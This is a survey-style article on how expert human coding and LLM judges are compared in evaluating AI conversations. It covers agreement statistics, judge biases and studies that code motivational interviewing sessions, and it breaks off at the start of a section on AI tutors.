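# Expert annotation and automated LLM judging in the evaluation of AI conversations

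## What expert coding and automated judging are, and how agreement is measured

In expert annotation of conversations, trained people read a transcript piece by piece and mark what each piece does. Content analysts and counselling researchers have coded text this way for decades. The method is now also used to evaluate AI systems that talk with pupils, patients and customers. A specialist might mark whether a chatbot found a pupil's mistake or asked about suicidal thoughts. The meaning of "expert" varies in this literature. It can refer to a clinician, a student with some training in the coding scheme, or someone with both clinical and coding training. A result that holds for one kind of expert may not hold for another.

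Human annotation is slow. For *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing automated judges in seven languages, annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers on five criteria and wrote down a reason each time. Each pair took 12 minutes on average, so the 2,205 pairs come to about 440 hours, even though most pairs were answers to everyday questions that required no specialist knowledge.

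An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that a researcher prompts to label or score conversations in place of experts. It can process thousands of conversations in the time an expert takes to read a handful. The usefulness of its labels depends on how closely they match the experts' labels, and on which codes, so much of the debate about LLM judges is about how to measure agreement.

### One conversation, two experts

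In an invented conversation, a pupil and an AI tutor exchange six turns, where a turn is one uninterrupted message by one party. In turn 1 the pupil asks whether 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 is right. In turn 2 the tutor replies that it isn't right yet and asks how the pupil got there. In turn 3 the pupil explains that they added the tops, then the bottoms. In turn 4 the tutor says that adding fractions requires a common denominator and asks for a number that 2 and 3 both go into. In turn 5 the pupil answers 6 and offers 2/6 as the new total. In turn 6 the tutor praises the 6 and writes out the solution, 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6.

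Before anyone can code this conversation, someone has to divide it into units. Dividing it by turn gives six units, three of them the tutor's. A researcher could also divide it by utterance, meaning a stretch of talk that does one thing. Each tutor turn then splits in two: a verdict and a question, a rule and a question, praise and a worked solution. Smaller units show more exactly where something happened, but the experts may disagree about where to divide the turns. The choice of unit also changes the reported rate, because the tutor gives away the answer in one of its three turns, or one of its six utterances, and both figures are correct.

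Next comes the codebook, the written set of definitions, examples and decision rules for the codes. A code is a defined feature that an annotator marks as present, absent or graded. This small codebook has three:

- *Locates the mistake*: the turn identifies the step at which the pupil went wrong.
- *Guiding question*: the turn asks something whose answer takes the pupil a step closer to the solution.
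- *Gives the answer*: the turn states the final result that the pupil was supposed to find.

Two experts, A and B, code the three tutor turns without seeing each other's labels.

| Tutor turn | Locates the mistake | Guiding question | Gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 | both no | A yes, B no | both no |
| Turn 4 | A yes, B no | both yes | both no |
| Turn 6 | both no | both no | both yes |

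They agree on seven of the nine decisions. On turn 2, A took "how did you get that?" as guidance, while B thought the tutor was finding out what the pupil had done. They settle on B's reading and add a rule to the codebook that a question about work the pupil has already finished does not count as guidance. On turn 4, A argues that stating the rule about common denominators tells the pupil what went wrong. B points out that the turn never mentions adding the denominators. They settle on "no" again and add a rule that a turn must refer to the pupil's own step to count as telling the pupil what went wrong.

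The label the experts settle on becomes the reference label, the human label against which a researcher later checks a judge. Experts can settle on a label through discussion, a third expert can break ties, or a larger group can vote. In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had five language-technology researchers label 600 everyday dialogues, then averaged their scores and took a majority vote for comparison tasks. Researchers have to measure agreement on the labels the experts gave before settling, because afterwards the labels are the same by construction. If the experts add a new rule, they also have to go back over the conversations they coded without it.

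One fault in the conversation does not appear in the table. In turn 5 the pupil offered 2/6, which is wrong in a new way (the denominators now match but the numerators haven't changed with them), and the tutor never addressed it. This is a cross-turn defect, because a reader can see it only by comparing turn 5 with turn 6, and none of the three codes covers it. Experts reading freely might well notice it, but neither experts nor an LLM judge using this codebook would have anywhere to record it.

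### The same conversation, given to a judge

To use an LLM judge for this task, a researcher writes a prompt that contains the code definitions, some or all of the transcript, and instructions about the form of the answer. Writing this prompt involves several choices, each of which can change the labels.

The first is how much of the conversation to show. Turn 6 contains a worked solution, but the judge needs the earlier turns to tell whether the pupil had already reached 5/6 and the tutor was only confirming it. If the judge sees turn 5 when labeling turn 4, however, the label may reflect how the pupil responded. That may be fine, as long as the experts saw the same turns. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe an early case of missing context in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They were comparing chatbots on questions with a follow-up, and when they split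 the two turns into separate prompts, GPT-4 had trouble finding the assistant's previous answer and judged against the wrong text. Putting both complete conversations into one prompt, with an instruction to concentrate on the second question, largely fixed this.

Judges who see a whole transcript can be asked to rate only part of it, though they are often asked to rate all of it. Tang and colleagues had judges rate an entire dialogue, or compare two, on ten dimensions such as accuracy, relevance and emotionality, and on overall quality. GPT-4o's overall ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with the averaged ratings of the five researchers, but only 0.44 when the calculation used just the rank order of the dialogues. A judge might rate the fractions lesson 6 out of 10 overall, but a developer could not tell from that score that the tutor started well and gave the answer away in its last turn.

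Zheng and colleagues described three set-ups for automated judging that people still use. In pairwise comparison, the judge compares two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score. Reference-guided grading adds a model solution to the prompt. Pairwise comparison picks up small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so six chatbots make 15 pairs and twenty make 190. Single-answer grading avoids this growth, but its scores shift when somebody replaces the judge model with a newer one. Coding a turn as yes or no is closest to single-answer grading, with a two-point scale and a much narrower question.

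A reference answer matters most where the judge might be wrong about the facts. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten mathematics questions, showing the answers in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 judgments it accepted a wrong answer as correct. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems on their own, but the wrong answer in the prompt misled it. Asking the model to work out its own solution before grading cut the failures to 6. Generating that solution in a separate step and then pasting it into the grading prompt cut them to 3. Models in 2026 can do simple arithmetic without this help, but a judge can still benefit from information it can't calculate, such as a note on what the pupil's misconception was.

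Researchers must also choose whether to ask about all the codes in one call or each in its own, and whether to ask for a written reason first. Mikhailov and colleagues tested all four combinations on twelve judges and scored them by macro-F1. For each label, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's uses of the label that are right) and recall (the share of the true cases it finds). Macro-F1 is the plain average of those values over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Separate calls made almost no difference when the prompt didn't ask for reasons, but when it did, they lowered the score for all twelve judges, by 3.0 points on average. The wording of the prompt had a larger effect on how the judges ranked. Across three versions of the prompt, the same judge came first every time in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion.

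Another problem is that an LLM judge's written reasons can support its verdict even when the verdict is wrong. Zheng and colleagues had counted these reasons as an advantage of LLM judges because a person can read them. In the newer study, people read the reasons behind verdicts that contradicted the human label, without seeing the answers, and tried to tell which verdict each reason supported. They chose the judge's wrong verdict in 87% of cases and the right one in 2%. A reason that fits its verdict is therefore poor evidence that the verdict is correct, though it gives an expert something to check.

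### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of units on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that raters who guess will also agree some of the time, and for a lopsided code they will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts that part:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share one would expect if the two raters handed out their labels independently, each keeping to their own overall rate. For a yes/no code that one rater marks at rate $a$ and the other at rate $b$,

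$$p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

The denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, and kappa is the fraction of it that the raters achieve. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when raters agree less often than expected by chance, but no particular value separates good agreement from bad.

Kappa in this form compares two raters and treats all disagreements alike. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled at random across the units. It works for any number of raters and allows missing labels, which is useful when six experts have each coded a different part of the data. It can also weight disagreements by distance, so that a 4 against a 5 on a five-point scale counts less than a 1 against a 5.

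For scores, many researchers report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the rated items rather than from differences between raters or error. The ICC is high if an expert and a judge both give high scores to the good conversations and low scores to the bad ones. Versions of the ICC differ in how they treat a constant offset. If a judge always scores exactly one point above the expert, a consistency ICC is perfect because it ignores the offset, while an absolute-agreement ICC is lower because it includes the offset. A consistency ICC is adequate for ranking chatbots, but a rule such as "send every conversation below 3 to a clinician" requires an absolute-agreement ICC.

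### When the code is rare

Many of the most important codes apply to few turns. If experts mark 50 of 1,000 turns, a prevalence of 5%, a judge that never flags anything agrees with them on the other 950 turns, or 95% of the time. But because the judge marks at rate 0, the agreement expected by chance is also $p_e = 0.05 \times 0 + 0.95 \times 1 = 0.95$, so kappa's numerator is 0 and kappa is 0.

A second judge flags 60 turns. Thirty of these are among the experts' 50 (true positives) and thirty are not (false alarms), which leaves 20 misses. The total number of errors is 50, so agreement is 95% again. Expected agreement is $0.05 \times 0.06 + 0.95 \times 0.94 = 0.896$, and

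$$\kappa = \frac{0.95 - 0.896}{1 - 0.896} \approx 0.52.$$

Kappa distinguishes the two judges, but recall and precision are needed to show what kind of errors the second one makes. Recall is the share of the experts' positives that the judge also marks, here 30 of 50, or 0.6. Precision is the share of the judge's positives that the experts also mark, here 30 of 60, or 0.5. Someone using this judge to look for users in danger would miss two in five of the turns the experts marked, and half the alerts would be false. Which error is worse depends on what happens after an alert, so it cannot be decided from a single coefficient.

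If the second judge, unchanged, rates conversations in which the code is ten times rarer, it still finds 60% of the positives and wrongly flags about 3% of the negatives.

| Per 1,000 turns | Judge that flags nothing | Judge that flags 60 | Second judge, rarer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by experts | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| True positives | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| Misses | 50 | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 0 | 30 | about 31 |
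| Agreement | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Recall | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Precision | undefined | 0.5 | 0.09 |

Agreement has risen, but kappa has fallen sharply and nine in ten alerts are now false, even though the judge hasn't changed. Precision and kappa measured on one dataset therefore poorly predict their values on another with a different prevalence. For the same reason, a test set enriched with positive cases will overstate how well a judge will perform on ordinary traffic.

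The second judge flags 60 turns and the experts flag 50, so the judge's estimate of prevalence is 6% when the true figure is 5%. The estimate is close only because the misses and false alarms partly cancel. With the rarer code, the same error rates turn a true prevalence of 0.5% into a reported 3.4%. A small expert-coded sample can correct such totals if it contains enough positives. A random sample of 200 turns at 5% prevalence will contain about ten, and a recall of 0.6 measured on ten cases is compatible with a true recall anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.9.

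Real data can look like this. In PRIMEAPE, the annotators chose which of two answers was less harmful, and in 94.6% of comparisons they called it a tie. A program that always answers "tie" reached a macro-F1 of 39.4 on safety, and only four of the twelve judges did better. On the Yoruba part of the safety data, three of the judges agreed with the human label just 6% of the time, because they almost always picked one answer over the other, even where people saw no difference. This is the opposite fault from that of the judge that flags nothing. Over all five criteria together, only one of the twelve judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was more accurate than a program that always gives the most common label, though nine beat it on macro-F1. The comparison slightly favors the program, because it takes the most common label from the test data themselves.

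### Reliability, validity and the experts' own agreement

All these coefficients measure reliability, the degree to which raters give the same label to the same thing. Validity, the degree to which the label measures what the researcher wants to know, needs other evidence. Suppose the tutoring codebook had defined a guiding question as any tutor sentence ending in a question mark. Two experts and an automated judge would agree almost perfectly, but the count would be nearly useless as a measure of teaching, because "Ready for the next one?" would count the same as the question about 2 and 3. Conversely, experts who disagree about what counts as empathy may measure it better than experts who agree on how often the word "sorry" appears.

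LLM judges may agree with one another even when their verdicts have little validity. The five best judges in PRIMEAPE agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.46 and with the human annotators at 0.28. On 8.9% of the comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and it differed from the human label. A majority vote of the five scored 48.9 in macro-F1, slightly below the best single judge at 49.4. Voting removes errors that judges make independently, but these judges made many of the same errors.

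Whether a kappa of 0.28 between automated judges and humans is good depends on how well the humans agree with each other. Mikhailov and colleagues could not calculate agreement between annotators because a single annotator labelled each comparison and a second person reviewed it. If two annotators working separately would reach 0.35, the judges are doing nearly as well as another person would, but if the annotators would reach 0.8, the judges are bad.

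A judge's agreement with experts is best read alongside the experts' agreement with each other, because disagreement between experts limits how high a judge can score. Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness, and some from turns on which competent people differ, such as turn 4 in the fractions lesson. A judge that always gave the correct label would still agree only 90% of the time with an expert who mislabels one turn in ten.

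A judge's agreement with experts should be measured in the same way as the experts' agreement with each other, but published comparisons often measure the two differently. If three experts are each right on 90% of turns for a yes/no code, with independent errors, any two of them agree on 82% of turns (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Their majority vote is right on about 97%. A judge that is also right on 90% of turns, with independent errors, agrees with that vote on 88%. Comparing the 88% with the 82% makes the judge seem better than the experts, although it is just as accurate as each of them. A fair test holds one expert out and compares both that expert and the judge with the remaining experts.

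Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing individuals with individuals, and their figures became the standard argument for LLM judging. Their 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, agreed with each other on 81% of votes, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 85%. Both figures exclude ties and cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. When these are included, the figures for the first turn of each conversation fall to 63% and 66%. Some of that fall is due to the added option, since guessing succeeds half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. But even after correcting for guessing, as kappa does, GPT-4's agreement with people drops from 0.70 to about 0.49. With or without the excluded cases, GPT-4 agrees with humans at least as often as they agree with each other. This comparison is the part of the result that deserves weight,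 because the absolute level of agreement depends heavily on which cases are excluded.

In the same study, when a labeller had disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgment. The labellers found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. GPT-4 may often have been right, but the result also means that if experts see a judge's label before giving their own, their reference labels will lean towards the judge's and agreement will look higher than it is.

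### Where LLM judging came from, and which biases remain

Researchers were already trying out language models as graders when Zheng and colleagues wrote the first systematic study of the practice in June 2023 and named it "LLM-as-a-judge". Chatbots had become too open-ended for multiple-choice tests, and collecting human votes was slow, so the team built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions with GPT-4 as grader. They compared GPT-4's grades with about 3,000 votes from labellers and another 3,000 from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. They also described three biases that researchers have been measuring since.

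Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave judges two very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%, and the inconsistent verdicts mostly favored whichever answer came first. Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of merit. To test for it, the team padded 23 answers containing a list with a rephrased copy of that list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. The evidence that judges prefer their own output was weaker. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the team did not think the data could establish whether the bias exists.

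Judges' preference for the answer shown first has faded in stronger models. In PRIMEAPE, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost no average preference for either position, while some small models still strongly favoured the first. But the three strong models still changed between 13% and 17% of their verdicts when the answers were swapped. Some of these changes may be random, since each judge answered only once per order. It still makes sense to use the usual remedy, which dates from 2023, of running both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times.

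Length bias has been more persistent. Ten of the twelve PRIMEAPE judges chose the longer answer more often than people did on the same pairs. On overall quality, the gap between judges and people was zero when the two answers were similar in length and 9 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Longer answers also tend to contain more, so this does not show that length itself is the cause. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, provides better evidence because it compared each answer with a wordier version that had the same meaning. The extra words affected the judges more than a change of order did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the size of the effect differs between model families, so a correction tuned on one company's model may fail on another's.

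The evidence on whether LLM judges favour their own output, or that of related models, is mixed. In PRIMEAPE, judges favoured a chatbot from their own family by 5 to 11 points in nine of twelve pairings, mostly on naturalness and overall quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output and nine marked it down, Claude Sonnet 4.5 most of all. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) covers a 20-model study by Jinming Yang and colleagues, probably the same one, and gives as its main finding that advanced models are no less prone to the bias and sometimes more so.

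Much of what looks like self-preference may come from judges' inability to solve the problems they are grading. A model that gets a problem wrong may also grade answers to it badly, and may prefer a wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tested this by comparing each judge's preference for its own answers with its preference for answers from another model of similar ability. On a set of mathematics problems, this reduced the measured self-preference by almost 99% on average. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, 7 of 11 models still showed self-preference. The bias is therefore real, but many earlier estimates of its size are probably too high.

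There is less evidence about the models of late 2026, since the newest judges in PRIMEAPE date from 2025. A researcher can't assume that a newer judge model has the same biases, or that it has lost them. But the basic tests are easy to repeat. The researcher can swap the order of two answers, or make one longer without adding content, and see whether the verdict changes.

The three biases do not matter equally for coding. A judge that labels one turn at a time does not choose between two answers, so position bias in its usual form cannot arise. Length could matter if a long tutor turn receives more codes simply because it is long. Self-preference is a concern whenever the judge and the chatbot under test come from the same model family. Using a judge from a different family helps with favouritism but does much less to reduce the errors that judges have in common. In PRIMEAPE, kappa was 0.30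 between judges from the same family and 0.29 between judges from different families.

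## Counselling sessions coded utterance by utterance

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counselling style for people who are unsure about changing a habit, usually drinking, smoking or drug use. The counsellor tries to get clients to voice their own reasons for changing, and doesn't argue for change. Whether a counsellor does this well depends on small details of phrasing, so trainers and researchers have long coded sessions to check it. Their codebooks are much more detailed than the three codes for the fractions lesson, which makes them a good test of whether a model can take over the coding.

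### Two codebooks and a short exchange

The Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) covers both speakers and gives every utterance exactly one code. The 2003 version had 19 codes for the counsellor and 9 for the client, and version 2.5, from 2010, makes finer distinctions among client utterances. The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) covers only the counsellor. A MITI coder counts certain behaviours in a 20-minute stretch and also rates the session from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including empathy.

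Suppose a smoker says, "I know it's bad for me. But my smoke break is the only time I get to myself." The first utterance is change talk, because it names a drawback of smoking. The second is sustain talk, because it gives a reason to keep smoking. The counsellor replies, "You know it's doing you harm. And on that break nobody needs anything from you. What else could give you that?"

The counsellor's first utterance is a simple reflection, which repeats or rephrases what the client said. The second is a complex reflection, because it adds a meaning the client hadn't expressed. A strict coder might object that "nobody needs anything from you" only rephrases "to myself", and much of the disagreement about MI codes is like this. The third utterance is an open question. "Could anything else give you that?" would be closed, since the client could answer yes or no.

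The client answers, "I don't know. I could ring my daughter, I suppose. She hates me smoking." The first utterance is neutral. The second suggests an alternative to smoking and the third gives a reason to stop, so both are change talk.

Session scores are ratios of these counts:

$$\text{R:Q} = \frac{\text{all reflections}}{\text{all questions}} \qquad \%\text{CR} = \frac{\text{complex reflections}}{\text{all reflections}}$$

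Here R:Q is 2 and %CR is 50%. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) uses the MITI thresholds, under which an R:Q of 1 is fair and 2 is good, and a %CR of 40% is fair and 50% is good. For the client, coders calculate the percentage of change talk. Published definitions differ on whether to count neutral utterances; in this exchange, the percentage is 75% without the neutral utterance and 60% with it. A fourth score, the percentage of MI-consistent responses, compares the responses the method prescribes with those it forbids. Advice, for example, is consistent if the client has agreed to hear it and inconsistent otherwise.

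Coding by hand takes a lot of skilled labour. For *GPTCoach* (2024), a study of a chatbot that coaches people on physical activity, the researchers hired six experienced MITI coders through a training agency, and three of them coded each of the 16 transcripts. The researchers also used a language model to code conversations, but with MISC, a different coding scheme, so its codes can't be compared directly with the experts'.

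### From trained classifiers to AutoMISC

Researchers tried to automate this coding well before LLM judges existed, first with programs that looked for linguistic features chosen by experts, and later with neural networks trained on coded sessions. Cao, Tanana and colleagues (2019), in *Observing Dialogue in Therapy*, worked on MISC codes for both speakers. They hoped the system could suggest responses to a therapist during a session and draw attention to change talk or sustain talk. *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies* (2021) added speech processing and focused on the counsellor. These classifiers needed many human-coded sessions, few of which are public, whereas a prompted LLM can start from the definitions in the manual.

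AutoMISC is a system of this newer kind. Mahmood, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, built it to evaluate MIBot, a chatbot that talks with smokers about quitting. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o splits each turn into utterances, which the prompt defines as complete thoughts. In one of the worked examples in the prompt, a client says in four short sentences that he can't stop, and the correct answer is four utterances. A client who repeats himself therefore adds to the sustain talk each time.
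2. GPT-4o labels each utterance, with up to five earlier turns as context, and justifies its choice in a sentence or two. A counsellor's utterance is a reflection, a question, another MI-consistent response, an MI-inconsistent response or "other". A client's is change talk, sustain talk or neutral.
3. The system adds up the labels into session scores.

To check the labels, two expert MI clinicians and two non-expert members of the team each coded ten of the study's 106 transcripts. These contained 821 utterances, 580 from the chatbot and 241 from clients. Mahmood and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa (agreement among a group of raters, corrected for chance) of 0.68 for the counsellor codes and 0.67 for the client codes.

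It is unclear whether AutoMISC was a member of that group. If it wasn't, the two figures show only how well four people agreed with each other. If it was, the model is in only four of the ten pairs of raters, so the figures still mostly reflect agreement between people. Either way, they are the wrong figures to quote for the model's accuracy.

The pairwise kappas in the appendix are more useful. AutoMISC agreed with the two clinicians at 0.63 and 0.58 on counsellor codes, and at 0.63 and 0.69 on client codes. Kappas for all pairs of raters ranged from 0.55 to 0.81, so the model's agreement with the clinicians was reasonably good but mostly in the lower half of the range. Mahmood and colleagues also report p-values below 0.001, but these only show that agreement was better than chance, which is to be expected from a trained coder or a modern model.

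### What the broad codes hide

AutoMISC's first version merged simple with complex reflections and open with closed questions. Later in 2025, Ali, Zhu and colleagues tested models on 19 counsellor and 17 client codes in *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts*. Each model first chose a broad group and then a code within it. GPT-4.1 did best, with 82% accuracy on the broad groups and 68% on the fine codes for counsellors, and 88% and 76% for clients. Its macro-F1 on the fine codes was only 0.42 for counsellors and 0.41 for clients, because it was much better at the common codes than at the rare ones.

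The reference labels came from four engineering students with no formal MI training, so their expertise was limited to the codebook the team trained them on. Clinicians met with them to resolve disagreements after the first five transcripts. The researchers revised their prompts and chose the model and the amount of context using the same 821 utterances that they used for the final scores, so those scores are probably somewhat too high.

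The fine codes also undercut the first paper's claim that MIBot seldom asked closed questions. In the ten transcripts that the students coded, 75 of the 154 questions were closed. AutoMISC had rated 98% of MIBot's responses as MI-consistent, against 92% in a public set of high-quality human sessions. That score counted every question as consistent, while the MISC formula counts only open ones. Mahmood and colleagues expected this difference to matter little because they thought closed questions were rare. If the 75 closed questions count against the chatbot, its score on the ten transcripts falls from nearly 100% to about 85%. Leaving them out of the calculation hardly changes the score, because the chatbot did almost nothing that MI forbids.

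Reflections are a worse problem. The students also coded ten human counselling sessions, 1,924 utterances in all, and the paper gives full counts of where they and GPT-4.1 agreed and differed. From these counts one can calculate the scores that each would have produced:

| | Chatbot sessions, students | Chatbot sessions, GPT-4.1 | Human sessions, students | Human sessions, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
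| Complex reflections as a share of all reflections | 24% | 38% | 38% | 10% |
| Change talk as a share of change and sustain talk | 63% | 68% | 69% | 78% |

The human counsellors used complex reflections more than the chatbot did according to the students' labels, but the chatbot used them almost four times as much as the humans according to GPT-4.1's labels. GPT-4.1 labelled 31 of 134 simple reflections as complex in the chatbot sessions, and 59 of 85 complex reflections as simple in the human sessions. Because the error changes direction with the kind of session, a correction based on one kind would make the labels for the other less accurate. The ratio of reflections to questions stays close to 1 in all four columns, so someone who looked only at that ratio would not notice the problem.

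The students' labels for the human sessions are not very reliable. Fleiss' kappa on the fine counsellor codes was 0.47 for these sessions, against 0.70 for the second half of the chatbot transcripts. The human sessions were transcribed from live speech, with interruptions, overlapping talk and some swapped speakers. But noisy reference labels alone are unlikely to explain a reversal this large.

Rare codes also affected the scores for the human sessions. Students marked 30% of client utterances as change talk in the chatbot sessions but 10% in the human ones, where there was much more small talk. GPT-4.1's recall for change talk was similar in both, at 93% and 88%, but its precision fell from 87% to 47%. In the human sessions, its accuracy on the three broad client codes was 85%, the same score a program would get by labelling every utterance neutral.

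### From utterance errors to session scores

None of these figures measures how well the text was split into units, which is the first step. Kappa requires all raters to label the same units, so the split has to be settled before agreement can be measured. Ali and colleagues used GPT-4o's split for every model they compared and report no separate check of it.

Errors in splitting turns into utterances can change a session's scores even when every utterance is labelled correctly. In the exchange with the smoker, if the splitter leaves the counsellor's two reflections together as one utterance, a coder will probably call it a complex reflection. R:Q then drops from 2 to 1 and %CR rises from 50% to 100%. Over a long session these errors may partly cancel out, but not if the splitter tends to join the same kinds of sentence. A better test would compare the system's session scores with those of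 people who divided and coded the raw turns themselves.

Session scores can be accurate even when many of the utterance labels are wrong. Ali and colleagues applied AutoMISC to 258 human sessions that MI practitioners had rated as high or low in quality. From the percentage of MI-consistent responses alone, they could classify 87% of the sessions correctly, compared with about 60% for always answering "high". Yet in the ten human sessions that the students coded, GPT-4.1 got only 46% of the fine-grained counsellor codes right. Session scores probably held up because the good and bad sessions differed so much in quality. In the first paper's analysis of these sessions, the average score was 92% for the good ones and 48% for the bad ones. The result therefore doesn't show that the system could rank two competent counsellors.

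Ali and colleagues also compared the codes with the smokers' confidence that they could quit. They gave each client code a value from −2 for strong sustain talk to +2 for strong change talk, and fitted a line through each session. Smokers whose lines sloped more steeply upward tended to show a larger rise in confidence a week later (a rank correlation of 0.28 over 106 people). The percentage of change talk had a correlation of 0.17, which was not statistically significant. In a master's thesis on AutoMISC and MIBot, Ali (2025) repeated the analysis with a second version of the chatbot and 93 people, and found a correlation of 0.20, just short of significance. The order of the codes seems to provide some information that the totals don't, although the link with confidence is weak.

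### A psychiatrist and a psychologist code the models

Jha and colleagues, at a psychiatric hospital in Bengaluru, used human coders throughout. An addiction psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist learned MITI 4.2.1 from its manual and twenty example transcripts, then practised on thirty more in three rounds of ten. To measure their agreement, they coded 100 new transcripts without being told which therapist, human or model, had produced each one.

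| What they coded | ICC |
|---|---|
| Four whole-session ratings | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| Questions | 0.99 |
| Complex reflections | 0.94 |
| Simple reflections | 0.89 |
| Giving information | 0.55 |
| Seeking collaboration | 0.42 |

These values are high, but they describe totals per transcript. Two coders can each count six complex reflections in a session without having marked the same six. Plain percentage agreement on complex reflections was 56%. Also, 15 of the 100 transcripts came from a model instructed to confront and lecture the client. The researchers included them so that forbidden behaviours would occur, but the extra spread between transcripts also tends to raise an ICC. The ICC for confrontation was 0.99, and probably nearly every instance was in those 15 transcripts.

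The study's main purpose was to test ten models as counsellors. The researchers kept the client's lines fixed and had each model write the therapist's next line, given the original conversation up to that point. On 34 real clinical sessions, they compared the three best models with the addiction psychiatrist who had conducted them. Of the models' reflections, 96% were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's. The ratio of reflections to questions (R:Q) was above 2.8 for the models and 1.2 for the psychiatrist. On a combined ranking that penalised wordiness, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 26 sessions and the psychiatrist in 7.

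Jha and colleagues warn that this may be an artefact of the measure. In a live session the best response is often "yeah", which earns no code, while a complex reflection counts towards competence every time. The psychiatrist's median utterance was 7 words long, and the three models' medians were between 27 and 46. The set-up also favoured the models, because the client always responded to what the psychiatrist had said and never to the models' lines. The study shows that models can write individual lines that score well under MITI, but not how a client would respond to an unbroken run of complex reflections.

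The 96% figure is puzzling because other studies found much lower rates. Jha and colleagues cite an earlier study that also kept the client's lines fixed and used MITI 4.2, in which three Chinese models produced complex reflections 24% to 31% of the time. The students who coded MIBot's sessions with MISC found 24%. The models and prompts differed, but so did the coders, and each team may have drawn the line between rephrasing and adding meaning differently. One of the two coders in Bengaluru had also written the human therapist's lines for a set of 96 model transcripts in another part of the study, and might have recognised them despite the blinding.

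### What the voice adds

MISC was written for spoken sessions, and coders who listen to a recording can hear cues that a transcript omits. A client who says "I suppose I could try" in a flat, hesitant voice may mean the opposite of what the words suggest. Han, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Multimodal Self-Consistency Reasoning in Coding Motivational Interviewing for Alcohol Use Reduction*, tested whether a model could use such cues. They took 898 client utterances from five recorded sessions with college students about drinking and gave each as a separate audio clip to Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts audio directly. They used four prompts, which focused on different features such as wording or tone of voice. The model answered each prompt three times, and a majority vote over the twelve answers labelled the utterance as change talk, sustain talk or neutral.

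| Input | Prompts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and transcript | all four | 50.2 |
| Audio only | all four | 46.4 |
| Audio only | without the tone-of-voice prompt | 44.2 |
| Transcript only | without the tone-of-voice prompt | 43.5 |

Han and colleagues conclude that sound matters because the audio version scored 46.4 and the transcript version 43.5. But the transcript version also had one fewer prompt. With the same three prompts, audio scored only 0.7 points higher than text, a difference that could easily be due to chance in five sessions. Removing the tone prompt lowered the audio score from 46.4 to 44.2, but this is weak evidence about tone in particular, because removing any one of the other prompts lowered the score too. The version that combined audio and text scored highest, as one would expect if each contains something the other lacks, but it also had the extra prompt.

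All of these scores are low. The audio-only version was right 53% of the time, compared with 44% for always answering "neutral". Some of its mistakes had little to do with the voice. When a client said that drinking during the week disrupted the next day's classes, the model tended to label the remark neutral, while human coders often count such a drawback as change talk. It made the opposite mistake with a wistful remark that things had been better in freshman year, which the coding rules treat as neutral. Stating those rules more fully in the prompt might help more than improving how the model processes audio. Adding context might too, since the model received each clip without the rest of the conversation.

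The codebook assumes that sessions are spoken. Mahmood and colleagues point out that intonation helps coders tell reflections from questions. "You want to stop" is a reflection if the voice falls and a question if it rises. In a typed chat, a question mark has to signal the difference. When AutoMISC scores MIBot's typed sessions against transcripts of spoken ones, the transcripts omit intonation that the typed sessions never had.

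## AI tutors: whether a reply finds the mistake and guides the student

Coders judge whether an AI tutor's reply succeeded, which is harder than using MISC to classify a counsellor's utterances by type. They have to work out the mathematics, find the student's mistake and decide how well the tutor dealt with it. Many replies deal with it only partly, so codebooks for AI tutors usually have a middle label between yes and no.

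### One mistake, five replies

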